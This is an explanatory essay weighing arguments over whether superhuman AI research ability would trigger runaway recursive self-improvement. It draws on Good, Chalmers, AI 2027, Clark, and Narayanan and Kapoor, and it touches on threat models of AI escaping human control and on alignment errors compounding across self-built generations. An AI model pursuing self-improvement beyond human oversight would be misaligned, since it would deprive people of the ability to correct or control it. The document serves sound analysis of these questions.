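# Would Superhuman AI Research Ability Produce Runaway AI Progress?

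## The dispute over defining superintelligence by tasks

Superintelligence usually means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea to 1965, when I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the now familiar definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

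AI companies have since taken up the idea. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that many of the largest AI organisations now treat artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks) as a target for the next decade. They then consider what might follow AGI, and describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Critics object that the word "superintelligence" has no clear meaning, and that a list of the things AI does better than people would be more accurate.

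### The charge of incoherence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made this objection in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to become far more advanced than it is today, but they call "superintelligent" AI "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

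They criticize a familiar diagram that ranks species along a spectrum of intelligence and shows a self-improving AI passing humans and continuing to rise. They first object that no such spectrum exists, because intelligence, especially as a comparison between species, is "not well defined, let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale".

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop this point. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and a system that does well in some may do badly in others. To reduce all this to one number, someone has to sort tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, and combine the scores. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, some Model Y that is about as plausible will give a very different figure, and no fact determines which is right. The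 problem also affects talk of an "intelligence explosion", since a curve of exponentially rising intelligence needs an ordering of intelligences on its vertical axis.

The second objection matters more to Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters for AI's effect on the world. Human biology has barely changed since prehistory, but human power has grown enormously because people accumulated knowledge and tools. In that sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their pre-technological ancestors. If tools count towards human ability, then so does AI, which is a tool. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

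The distinction also splits the usual worry into two steps. An AI system might become more and more capable, and a very capable system might then acquire enough power to escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, so the incoherence charge is not a prediction that AI progress will stall. They disagree with the superintelligence camp about the second step, because they think people can stop capable systems from gaining that kind of power.

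Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that few real-world cognitive tasks are like chess, where machines beat people so thoroughly that a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine. They attribute that gap mainly to speed. In many other tasks, they think, there is a large "irreducible error" that no skill can remove because the events themselves are partly random, and human performance is already close to that limit. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

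In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarize their position as the claim that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The conceptual objection applies to definitions that place AI on a single scale of intelligence. A definition by tasks is meaningful, and the objection to it rests on a prediction about how far AI can exceed human performance, which evidence could overturn.

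### The definition that remains

A task-based definition describes an AI by the tasks it does better than humans, rather than by a single quantity called intelligence. People on both sides of the argument use such definitions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on the security risks of advanced AI, refers to specific capabilities instead of AGI because AI ability is uneven. Models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". The paper highlights three capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research and development. It still uses the word superintelligence for systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks.

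In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that even humans are truly general. The group includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a prominent sceptic of current methods. They want AI to specialise, and propose the goal of a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. It is therefore possible to criticise the idea of general intelligence without rejecting superhuman performance.

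Task-based definitions can also be ambiguous. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Aguilera Briones used five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. (One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise illustrates the problem but does not measure it.) The choice of humans is especially problematic. Genewein and colleagues require AI to outperform large organisations of people, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor require it to outperform people who already have AI to help them, and a system could meet the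 first standard without meeting the second.

### The charge of equivocation

The meaning of "superintelligence" can easily change partway through an argument. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to augment human intellect, notes that Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass humans in one area and are useless outside it. Its examples are Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi.

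The charge is that defenders gather evidence for the narrow sense and draw conclusions in the broad one, treating AI's wins at chess, Go and some examination as progress towards a mind that surpasses humans at everything. But a win at one task is evidence about other tasks only if the abilities tend to go together. In humans they may do so to some degree, which is why an IQ test might reveal something about a person beyond skill at IQ tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to assume the same of machines. Language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, already score above the human average on such tests, but this does not establish that they have human-level general intelligence. The two philosophers apply the same rule to sceptics, arguing that a bizarre failure at one easy task does not show that a system lacks broad ability.

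A smaller version of the slide can happen within a single profession. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this reveals remarkably little about its ability to practise law, because the exam mainly tests subject knowledge, which language models retrieve well, and tests a lawyer's practical skills much less. Any claim that AI beats humans at "law" or "AI research" depends on construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its designers want it to measure.

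### The super-sized machines

The defenders' general answer to the incoherence charge is that a comparison can be unclear in some cases and obvious in others. They draw on a parody that Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) published on April Fools' Day, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which claims to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human. It argues that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it might refer to height, weight, volume, or the logarithm of girth times the square of height, and that a machine and a human together will always be larger than the machine alone. Scott Alexander applies the parody to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress. He grants that there is no clear answer to whether a snake forty feet long and six inches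 wide is larger than a person, but says a jumbo jet plainly is. Likewise, nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who denied it would make bad predictions about both. The online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same reply using chimpanzees, under the heading *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*

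This does refute the idea that comparison requires a single scale. A jumbo jet exceeds a person in length, weight and volume, so it is larger however those are weighted. But the equivocation charge still stands, and a footnote in the parody illustrates it. Lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions", which is poor evidence that machines larger than people in every dimension are coming.

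Alexander also answers the claim that superintelligence is impossible. He agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible, but sees no reason why today's best humans should already have reached that minimum. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasting skill around 1985 and went on to identify "superforecasters" who beat the previous best, and better ways of pooling their judgments came later. Alexander suggests that a critic in 1980 would have thought no one could forecast better than professional pundits. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that their view already includes such gains, since they count tools and training as part of human ability, and that the minimum itself changes as data improve. They claim that heavy computation doesn't give AI the decisive edge in forecasting that it has in chess. This part of the dispute concerns particular tasks, each of which needs its own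 evidence.

### AI research as one of the tasks

Some defenders accept the critics' definition and focus on two tasks, AI research and the design of the chips that AI runs on. They argue that a system superhuman at these tasks could build a better system, which would be even better at building the next one. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. The two sides disagree about whether it would lead to runaway growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising because of its own results.

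Runaway growth requires more than the absence of a ceiling. Something that doubles every year has no ceiling, but its growth rate stays the same. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, the growth is runaway, and in theory the quantity becomes infinite at the end of the second year. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues note that real systems meet friction long before then, and the growth curve usually bends into an S. They regard the point where it would bend for AI research as unknown. Alexander treats recursive self-improvement as the key disagreement between the camps, while Narayanan and Kapoor say little about it because they expect limits outside the AI to apply even if it improves itself.

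### What goes into AI progress

The argument depends on what AI research consumes. **Research labour** is the thinking, coding and analysis that people or AI systems do. **Experiment compute** is the computing power researchers use to test ideas. **Training compute** is the computing power used to produce a finished model, and running that model for users takes more. **Data** are the material a model learns from, including text written by people and, increasingly, records of the model's own attempts at tasks. **Chips** are the processors that supply all this computing power, and making more of them requires both design work and factory output.

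Research also produces better algorithms, which raise **software efficiency**, the amount of AI capability that given hardware provides. Researchers commonly measure it by how much computation a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In 2012 the program AlexNet set a record on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, and the computation needed to match it has since fallen by a factor of about 3 a year. A later estimate, for modern models across many tests, is a factor of about 6 a year.

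Genewein and colleagues combine this with two trends in hardware. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and spending on computing has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade. The product is 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the computation used for the largest training runs. Multiplying by the lower figure for algorithms gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", the amount of computing that would be needed with older algorithms to match today's hardware and software combined. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound.

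All of these quantities have units, which intelligence lacks, so we can discuss their growth without settling whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale. But they don't directly measure capability, which is what people care about. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute would bring exponential growth in capability, only linear growth, or something in between.

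### From methods to use

A better model takes time to change the world after a laboratory finishes it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption (a person, team or firm deciding to use a product) and **diffusion**, the wider social process through which adoption spreads. Diffusion may require firms to reorganise, and norms and laws to change. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage.

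| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers extend what AI can do | Large language models |
| Applications | Developers build products on those methods | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Users take up the products and learn to work with them | Individuals creating simple apps |
| Adaptation | Organisations, habits and rules change to suit the technology | Extreme personalisation |

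Deployment, in the sense of making a product available, is different from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. AI research belongs in the first row of the table. Narayanan and Kapoor place most of AI's benefits and risks in the rows below it, and they intend their argument for slow impact to hold even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

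## The case that superhuman research ability starts a runaway loop

The argument for a runaway loop dates from 1965, when I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

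Good's argument assumes a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but it relies only on the machine's skill at designing machines. A system that was superhuman at AI research and mediocre at everything else could start the process equally well. The argument also has a gap, because a machine that designs a better machine produces one improvement, and an explosion requires a long series of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, later recast the idea as a question about "cognitive reinvestment", asking how much further ability a system gains when it applies its existing ability to improving itself.

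### An explosion without a scale of intelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), first in terms of intelligence. Suppose people build an AI somewhat more intelligent than themselves, and any gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. That AI can then build one somewhat more intelligent than itself, and so can its successor. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations bring a gain of more than a hundredfold.

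The claim that AI can improve AI is compatible with exponential growth, runaway growth, and progress that levels off. If every generation takes a year, the hundredfold gain takes 49 years and growth is only exponential. If better systems also work proportionately faster, each generation takes about 9% less time than the one before. The same 49 generations then take just under eleven years, and growth is runaway in the strict sense. If instead the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every system still builds a better one, but the total gain never reaches 22%.

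Chalmers's second version of the argument replaces intelligence with any capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more G is correspondingly better at making systems with still more G. Another capacity, H, tends to rise when G does. If people can build systems with more G than they have, and nothing intervenes, then G grows with each generation of systems and H rises too. G might be skill at AI research, and H might be skill at proving theorems or finding flaws in software.

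This is the most direct answer to the incoherence charge. Chilson and Schwitzgebel objected that a curve of exploding intelligence has no definite quantity on its vertical axis, but Chalmers's curve has G there. AI research is also a bundle of skills, and a system may be excellent at coding and poor at deciding what to test, so a critic can raise the same objection about research ability. But research skills have a natural common measure in their output. Researchers can measure how fast software efficiency rises when a given system does the research on a given stock of chips, whatever its mix of skills.

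This answer makes the link between G and H an empirical claim, which may hold for theorem-proving and fail for diplomacy. Chalmers allows that the argument could fail at that link, or that no self-amplifying capacity may exist. He also allows that one may exist but a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop could keep it from having its effect.

### The argument in numbered form

Put together with what later defenders have added about computing, the argument runs as follows.

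1. AI research consists largely of intellectual tasks, such as choosing questions, designing and coding experiments, and interpreting results.
2. AI systems will come to do these tasks at least as well as the best human researchers, and cheaply enough for a company to run them in large numbers.
3. Such systems will build successors that do AI research better still, and the successors will do the same in their turn.
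4. The gains will not shrink, and the generations will not lengthen, fast enough to prevent acceleration.
5. Shortages of computing power, slow chip production and deliberate restraint will not stop the process before AI has gone far beyond people.
6. Ability at other cognitive tasks will rise along with ability at AI research.

If all six premises hold, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work will follow soon after AI that matches them at AI research. None of the premises refers to a general quantity of intelligence. A person can also accept some of the premises and reject others. For example, someone can grant that AI will completely automate AI research and still expect a plateau, because additional research effort yields less and less progress or because there aren't enough chips.

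Superintelligence could also arrive without the loop. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to it from AGI: recursive improvement, more computing power, new paradigms in AI, and large collectives of AI agents whose joint ability exceeds that of any member. They suggest that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would already amount to superintelligence.

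### Copies, data and the division of labour

Much of the modern case for the loop rests on the fact that AI systems, unlike human researchers, can be copied along with everything they have learned. A company can run the copies at the same time and pass what one learns to the rest. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years and costs a great deal. A company with an artificial researcher could run 20 times as many copies within hours by taking chips away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the same budget would pay for 18 times as many artificial researchers after about fifteen months. Genewein and colleagues add that this covers only the thinking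 part of research, since artificial researchers still have to run experiments.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a wider range of mechanisms that could drive the loop. The obvious one is design, in which an AI produces better code, architectures or chip layouts for the next AI. They compare this with genetic evolution.

A second mechanism is data, which they compare with human culture. A model can use extra computing power to improve on its first answer to a problem, and its makers can then train the next model on the improved answers. AlphaZero reached superhuman play this way, learning from its own games while its design stayed fixed.

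The remaining mechanism is specialisation. When agents divide up their work, they free some resources, and the gains can compound if they reinvest those resources in more agents and finer specialisation. Genewein and colleagues are unsure how much this will matter, because most of today's AI teams consist of one general-purpose model given different instructions, and their gains come mainly from working in parallel.

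Weak forms of recursive improvement already exist. Programs have searched for better neural network designs and training settings for years, and AI systems help design chips. People still direct these efforts, and none of them shows that a loop without people would speed up. Genewein and colleagues call the dynamics of self-improvement "poorly understood" and think it might fizzle out fairly quickly.

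### The ladder in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, presents the argument as a dated sequence of four stages. Each stage has a speed-up factor, which is how many times faster a company makes algorithmic progress with the AI than its human staff would alone. With a factor of 5, the company makes five years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year. The factor doesn't include progress from added computing power.

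| Rung | What the system can do | Speed-up factor | Time needed for one year of human-only progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, but much faster and in many copies | 5 | About ten weeks |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | 25 | About two weeks |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better than the best human at AI research | 250 | About a day and a half |
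| Superintelligence | Is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | Less than four and a half hours |

The forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each level of AI capability to the next, then divided by the speed-up AI would provide along the way. Steps that might take people decades shrink to months. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and the highest level is within reach about a year later.

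The upper factors are judgements, since nobody has observed a system that multiplies the speed of research by 250. The table shows what a self-amplifying research ability would look like if it existed, but it isn't independent evidence that one does. Unlike the other steps, the last one goes from AI research to every cognitive task, so it depends on Chalmers's link between G and H.

The group has since moved its dates in both directions. In December 2025 it published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the original forecast, mainly because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update from November 2026. Going by its title, the group now thinks the intelligence explosion is likely in 2027 after all. Changes this large within nineteen months are a reason to distrust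 any particular year, though they bear less on whether the loop would run away once it began.

Scott Alexander's 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project gave a looser window of two to ten years for the loop to start. Alexander called the loop "our key point of disagreement" with Narayanan and Kapoor, who had predicted that the automation of AI development would increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement arrives. Alexander agrees with that prediction, because his group's model contains no discontinuities and even an exponential or faster curve is smooth. He is right that smoothness fits both views, so a gradual rise in AI's share of the research cannot settle the dispute. Stronger evidence for the loop would be AI progress that speeds up as that share rises.

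### Forecasts of full automation

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. He meant a system powerful enough to plausibly build its own successor without help. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought that a small model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two. The most advanced models would be harder, because they cost far more and depend on many people working very hard.

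Clark believes that AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, and that nobody yet knows how much of AI research it can automate. He asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, but most of the time people enlarge a working system, fix what breaks and enlarge it again. Clark doubts that AI can invent radically new ideas yet, but thinks it could improve itself without them, at a slower rate.

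He also reports evidence on the other side. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move no expert had expected. Ten years later it is still the standard example of machine insight, and Clark takes the lack of a more impressive successor as a weak sign against AI creativity.

In September 2026 a much larger group made the case to governments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found deep learning, as well as Clark and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. They argue that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more because AI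 systems are easy to copy. Those systems would then help to build better ones, and the effective workforce would grow again. They think preliminary evidence suggests that this feedback could overcome both diminishing returns to research labour and the tasks that resist automation.

According to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), a Hungarian news report, some of the modelling behind the paper has progress running ten times faster within eighteen months of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This speedup would fall between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher on the *AI 2027* ladder, if the two measures of progress are comparable. The authors present an intelligence explosion as possible. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*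 (2026), a Greek report, lists the obstacles they think could slow or prevent it: limits on hardware, the difficulty of automating everything, and diminishing returns.

The list of names shows that the idea has support well beyond a few forecasters, but it is weak evidence about growth rates. Several authors work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, although they signed in a personal capacity. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Company researchers may know more about the newest systems, or they may have joined because they already expected fast progress.

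### Three senses of superhuman research ability

The critics accused defenders of using evidence for a narrow kind of superintelligence to draw conclusions about a broad kind. The same thing can happen with "superhuman at AI research", which has at least three meanings.

In the weakest sense, superhuman research ability means beating people at research problems when someone else has chosen the question and how to score the answers. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to propose programs and automatic tests to select among them. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to chip circuits. These are useful contributions to AI, but people decided which problems were worth solving, and they might still be deciding after many more such successes. The tasks that AI does best may also be unrepresentative of research. Clark notes that writing kernels,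 the code that maps mathematical operations onto a chip, suits AI unusually well because a program can check the result.

In a more demanding, economic sense, a system has superhuman research ability if it produces more research than a human staff at equal cost. The cost condition matters because almost any competent system could outproduce a small team if its owner spent enough on it. A system that meets this standard could transform AI progress without causing runaway growth. Suppose that software efficiency triples every year, and that a company replaces its researchers with AI that does ten times as much research for the same money. If progress rises in proportion, efficiency will triple about every five weeks. But if the AI staff never improves, the speed-up will happen only once, and efficiency will keep tripling at that same rate.

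Ordinary tools can also speed up the making of better tools. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see the present use of AI in AI research as the first stage of Good's feedback loop, while others see something closer to the change from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets. Programmers used better languages to write better languages, but this did not cause runaway progress in software.

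The loop also needs a system that can build a successor better than itself at building successors, and each successor must be able to do the same. A successor can be better without being cleverer. If research halves the computing power needed to run an artificial researcher of the same skill, a company can run twice as many on the same chips, and the larger workforce can look for the next halving. Genewein and colleagues accept that AI no better than people at research could speed up AI development through numbers and speed alone. So the company in the example avoids a feedback loop only if its gains in software efficiency do nothing for its own AI staff, which is unlikely. Whether the loop then accelerates depends on how many doublings of software efficiency each doubling of research effort produces.

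A system could fulfil Clark's prediction by following a known method with more chips, and produce a successor no better than a human team would have made. His 60% is therefore a probability that AI research will be automated, and the probability of an explosion must be lower unless automation guarantees one. *AI 2027* uses the terms "superhuman coder" and "superhuman AI researcher" to describe how much work AI can do, and repeated improvement enters its forecast when such systems make the superintelligent researcher. Chan and colleagues rely on economic superiority when they count copies, and on self-improvement when they say that better successors will enlarge the workforce. Evidence that copies are cheap supports only the claim of economic superiority.

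### What repetition requires

To repeat the step, a person or an AI must be able to recognise a better successor. On a set problem, the score is enough. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody has a way to measure general ability that gives detailed feedback, works beyond the human level and can keep pace as the systems improve. They consider this one of the most plausible practical reasons for self-improvement to stall. Without such a measure, a loop might select systems that merely look better on the available tests. AI could help to write and run the tests, but developers would then need reasons to trust those tests too.

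Errors can compound along with gains. Clark gives the example of a technique for making AI systems act as their makers intend, with 99.9% accuracy in each generation. Accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. The calculation assumes that no generation repairs the faults it inherits, which is pessimistic if people or AI systems can detect those faults through evaluation.

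The theoretical obstacle posed by Gödel's incompleteness theorems seems less serious. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the new version will do better. Such a machine needs complete knowledge of itself, and the theorems limit what it can prove. But AI companies work by trial and measurement, and they replace models without waiting for a proof. The theorems therefore restrict guaranteed self-improvement more than they restrict self-improvement that can fail.

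### From research skill to other abilities

Even a loop that ran perfectly would at first produce AI that is extremely good at AI research. Superintelligence is much broader. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligent system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. The system must do this in a tenth of the time or less, across virtually all tasks. The hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010, so that they can't build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer.

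Superhuman ability in AI research would probably carry over to other fields to some extent, because a company could direct its superhuman researchers towards training AI better for medicine, law or any other field it cared about. Alexander adds that many tasks look slow to learn only because present systems learn inefficiently. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. He sees no reason why learning efficiency should stop improving at the human level.

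The carry-over is most plausible where a computer can supply both the practice and the score. AlphaZero could play as many games of chess as its hardware allowed, and a computer could determine the winner from the rules. A system learning to run a hospital cannot practice or be scored this way. Better research methods may reduce how much experience it needs, but they do not provide an accurate, inexpensive simulation of a hospital.

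Genewein and colleagues also discuss a possible "abstraction barrier" that would affect research itself. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton, and think it very unlikely that the model would reason its way to general relativity. If Clark is right that AI research mostly resembles Lego, such a barrier might hardly slow the loop, but it could still keep the resulting systems from surpassing people in sciences that depend on new concepts. Genewein and colleagues think that large collectives of AI systems might surpass human ability even if each member stayed near it, although any new concept about the physical world would still need to be tested against that world.

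## The case that limits outside the AI still hold

Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI might learn to improve AI, but they expect conditions outside the AI to determine how much the improvement matters. Their case combines a claim about capability with a claim about effects, and readers on both sides often conflate the two.

The capability claim is that AI capability will rise slowly because better design cannot supply everything developers need to build stronger systems. The effects claim is that jobs, firms and laws will change at their own pace even if capability rises very fast. Clinical trials can limit both capability and effects. If an AI designs a promising drug in an afternoon, patients still wait about ten years for the trials, which limits the AI's effects. If the AI also needs trial results to learn which drugs work in people, the wait limits its capability too.

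Only a limit on capability could stop the loop. A company might run a system in its own data centre that is superhuman at every kind of research, while hospitals and law firms carry on much as before. Good would then be right about the explosion and Narayanan and Kapoor about its effects, at least for a while.

### What better design cannot supply

The capability claim rests mainly on the need to learn from the world. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars in a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in his reply for the AI Futures Project. Both improved through a feedback loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, the driving produced better data, and engineers used the data to improve the software. AlphaZero went through its loop in hours, but the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the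 last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes are costly and simulations are poor. They add that an AI pushing beyond existing knowledge in fields such as medicine or economic policy will probably need experiments on people and organisations, and that societies probably won't let developers expand such experiments quickly.

Alexander again answers that AI may come to learn from much less experience. ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and an efficient enough learner might learn a lot of social science from them. This is a fair answer where the information already exists, but it doesn't help where nobody has run the experiment. If a drug has a side effect that appears after five years, even a perfect learner has to wait five years to observe it.

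AI research is closer to AlphaZero's situation than to the car's. Most of its experiments run on computers, and a failed one hurts nobody. But it can run short of data, and also of computing power, which needs separate treatment. In a June 2024 post called *AI scaling myths*, Narayanan argued that companies were already using all the readily available sources of data. YouTube has about 150 billion minutes of video, but much of it is music, still images or game footage. He estimated that transcripts of the rest would come to less than the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model Llama 3 had already been trained on. He concluded that more data would always exist, but at a rising price. Models have improved a great deal since then, partly by learning from their own attempts at problems, so a shortage of human text has not been the barrier it seemed. Such practice works best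 where a program can check the answer, which matters for Narayanan's later predictions.

### Their position on recursive self-improvement

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that recursive self-improvement might be possible and might accelerate AI methods without bound. But they thought gradual automation was more likely, because developers already relied heavily on AI.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, argues that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence because the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI "cannot be overcome by improving their technical design". This covers both the capability claim and the effects claim, but the examples mostly concern deployment. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising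 it. Obstacles of this kind do not slow AI laboratories. Alexander points out that the laboratories face little regulation, are unusually skilled at using AI, and already use their newest models in their own research.

In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. The footnote is compatible with the claim that no improvement in design could loosen the bottlenecks, as long as Narayanan and Kapoor are confident of that claim but not certain. Self-improvement would then matter because a system far more capable than its designers might get round the bottlenecks in ways that nobody has foreseen. Alexander suggests, for example, that a superintelligence could influence bureaucracies into cutting red tape.

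In remarks published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Narayanan said that self-improvement, if it happened, would follow the usual patterns of adoption. He gave his fullest account in a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). The earlier guide described the field as nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but in the keynote Narayanan says it is achievable in the laboratory and that little follows from it. He separates self-improvement from three other goals (humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence) and argues that none of the four implies any other.

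He also complains that nobody knows what a company would mean if it announced that its AI had built its own successor. The AI might have suggested many small changes to a model and kept those that tested well, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search" (hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training). Or it might have replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose work feeds into AI. Only something close to the second would produce the progress that defenders of the loop predict, but a company could truthfully make the same announcement after achieving only the first.

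Narayanan expects the near future to lie towards the modest end, because AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can verify. He thinks self-improvement could greatly increase speed and efficiency, which are verifiable, but not creativity, which isn't verifiable and for which researchers lack even a clear test. He suggests that when people think creatively, they use better internal representations of a problem than AI has and improve them as they work, which would explain why someone can sleep on a problem and solve it the next day. He presents this as a hypothesis that still needs experiments.

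Narayanan concedes a good deal to the other side with this prediction. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI improves through better algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed, so software efficiency is the quantity that would have to grow at a runaway pace. Since cheaper artificial researchers would also be more numerous, Narayanan seems to accept the first few rounds of the feedback loop and to dispute only whether uncreative researchers would keep finding improvements. They might soon run out, but a lack of creativity is a limit inside the AI that AI research could in principle remove, so it doesn't support the claim that the bottlenecks are external.

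In his keynote, Narayanan uses medicine as an example of an external bottleneck. People expect superintelligence to cure cancer, but trials often require thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, so he concludes that no laboratory can reach superintelligence by computation alone. The conclusion follows if superintelligence means the power to change the world, as he and Kapoor prefer to define it. Alexander would call a system superintelligent once it designed the cure, even if patients had to wait for it. He and Narayanan therefore disagree only about the definition of superintelligence, unless the AI needs the trial results to design the cure, in which case they also disagree about the facts.

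Narayanan and Kapoor have also narrowed the claim about effects. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they explained that the argument from slow adoption in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay applies to the labour market but not to misuse, since an attacker doesn't need to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. For misuse, they rely instead on an argument about whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more and how well society prepares. A fast rise in capability could therefore do harm quickly even if the economy took decades to adjust.

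### Herding in research

The number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor question whether more papers mean more progress. They suggest measuring progress by how often a field's central ideas change. AI has a poor record on that measure, because its researchers tend to crowd around whatever is popular. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades before these came to dominate the field, as the transformer has for most of the past decade despite its well-known limitations.

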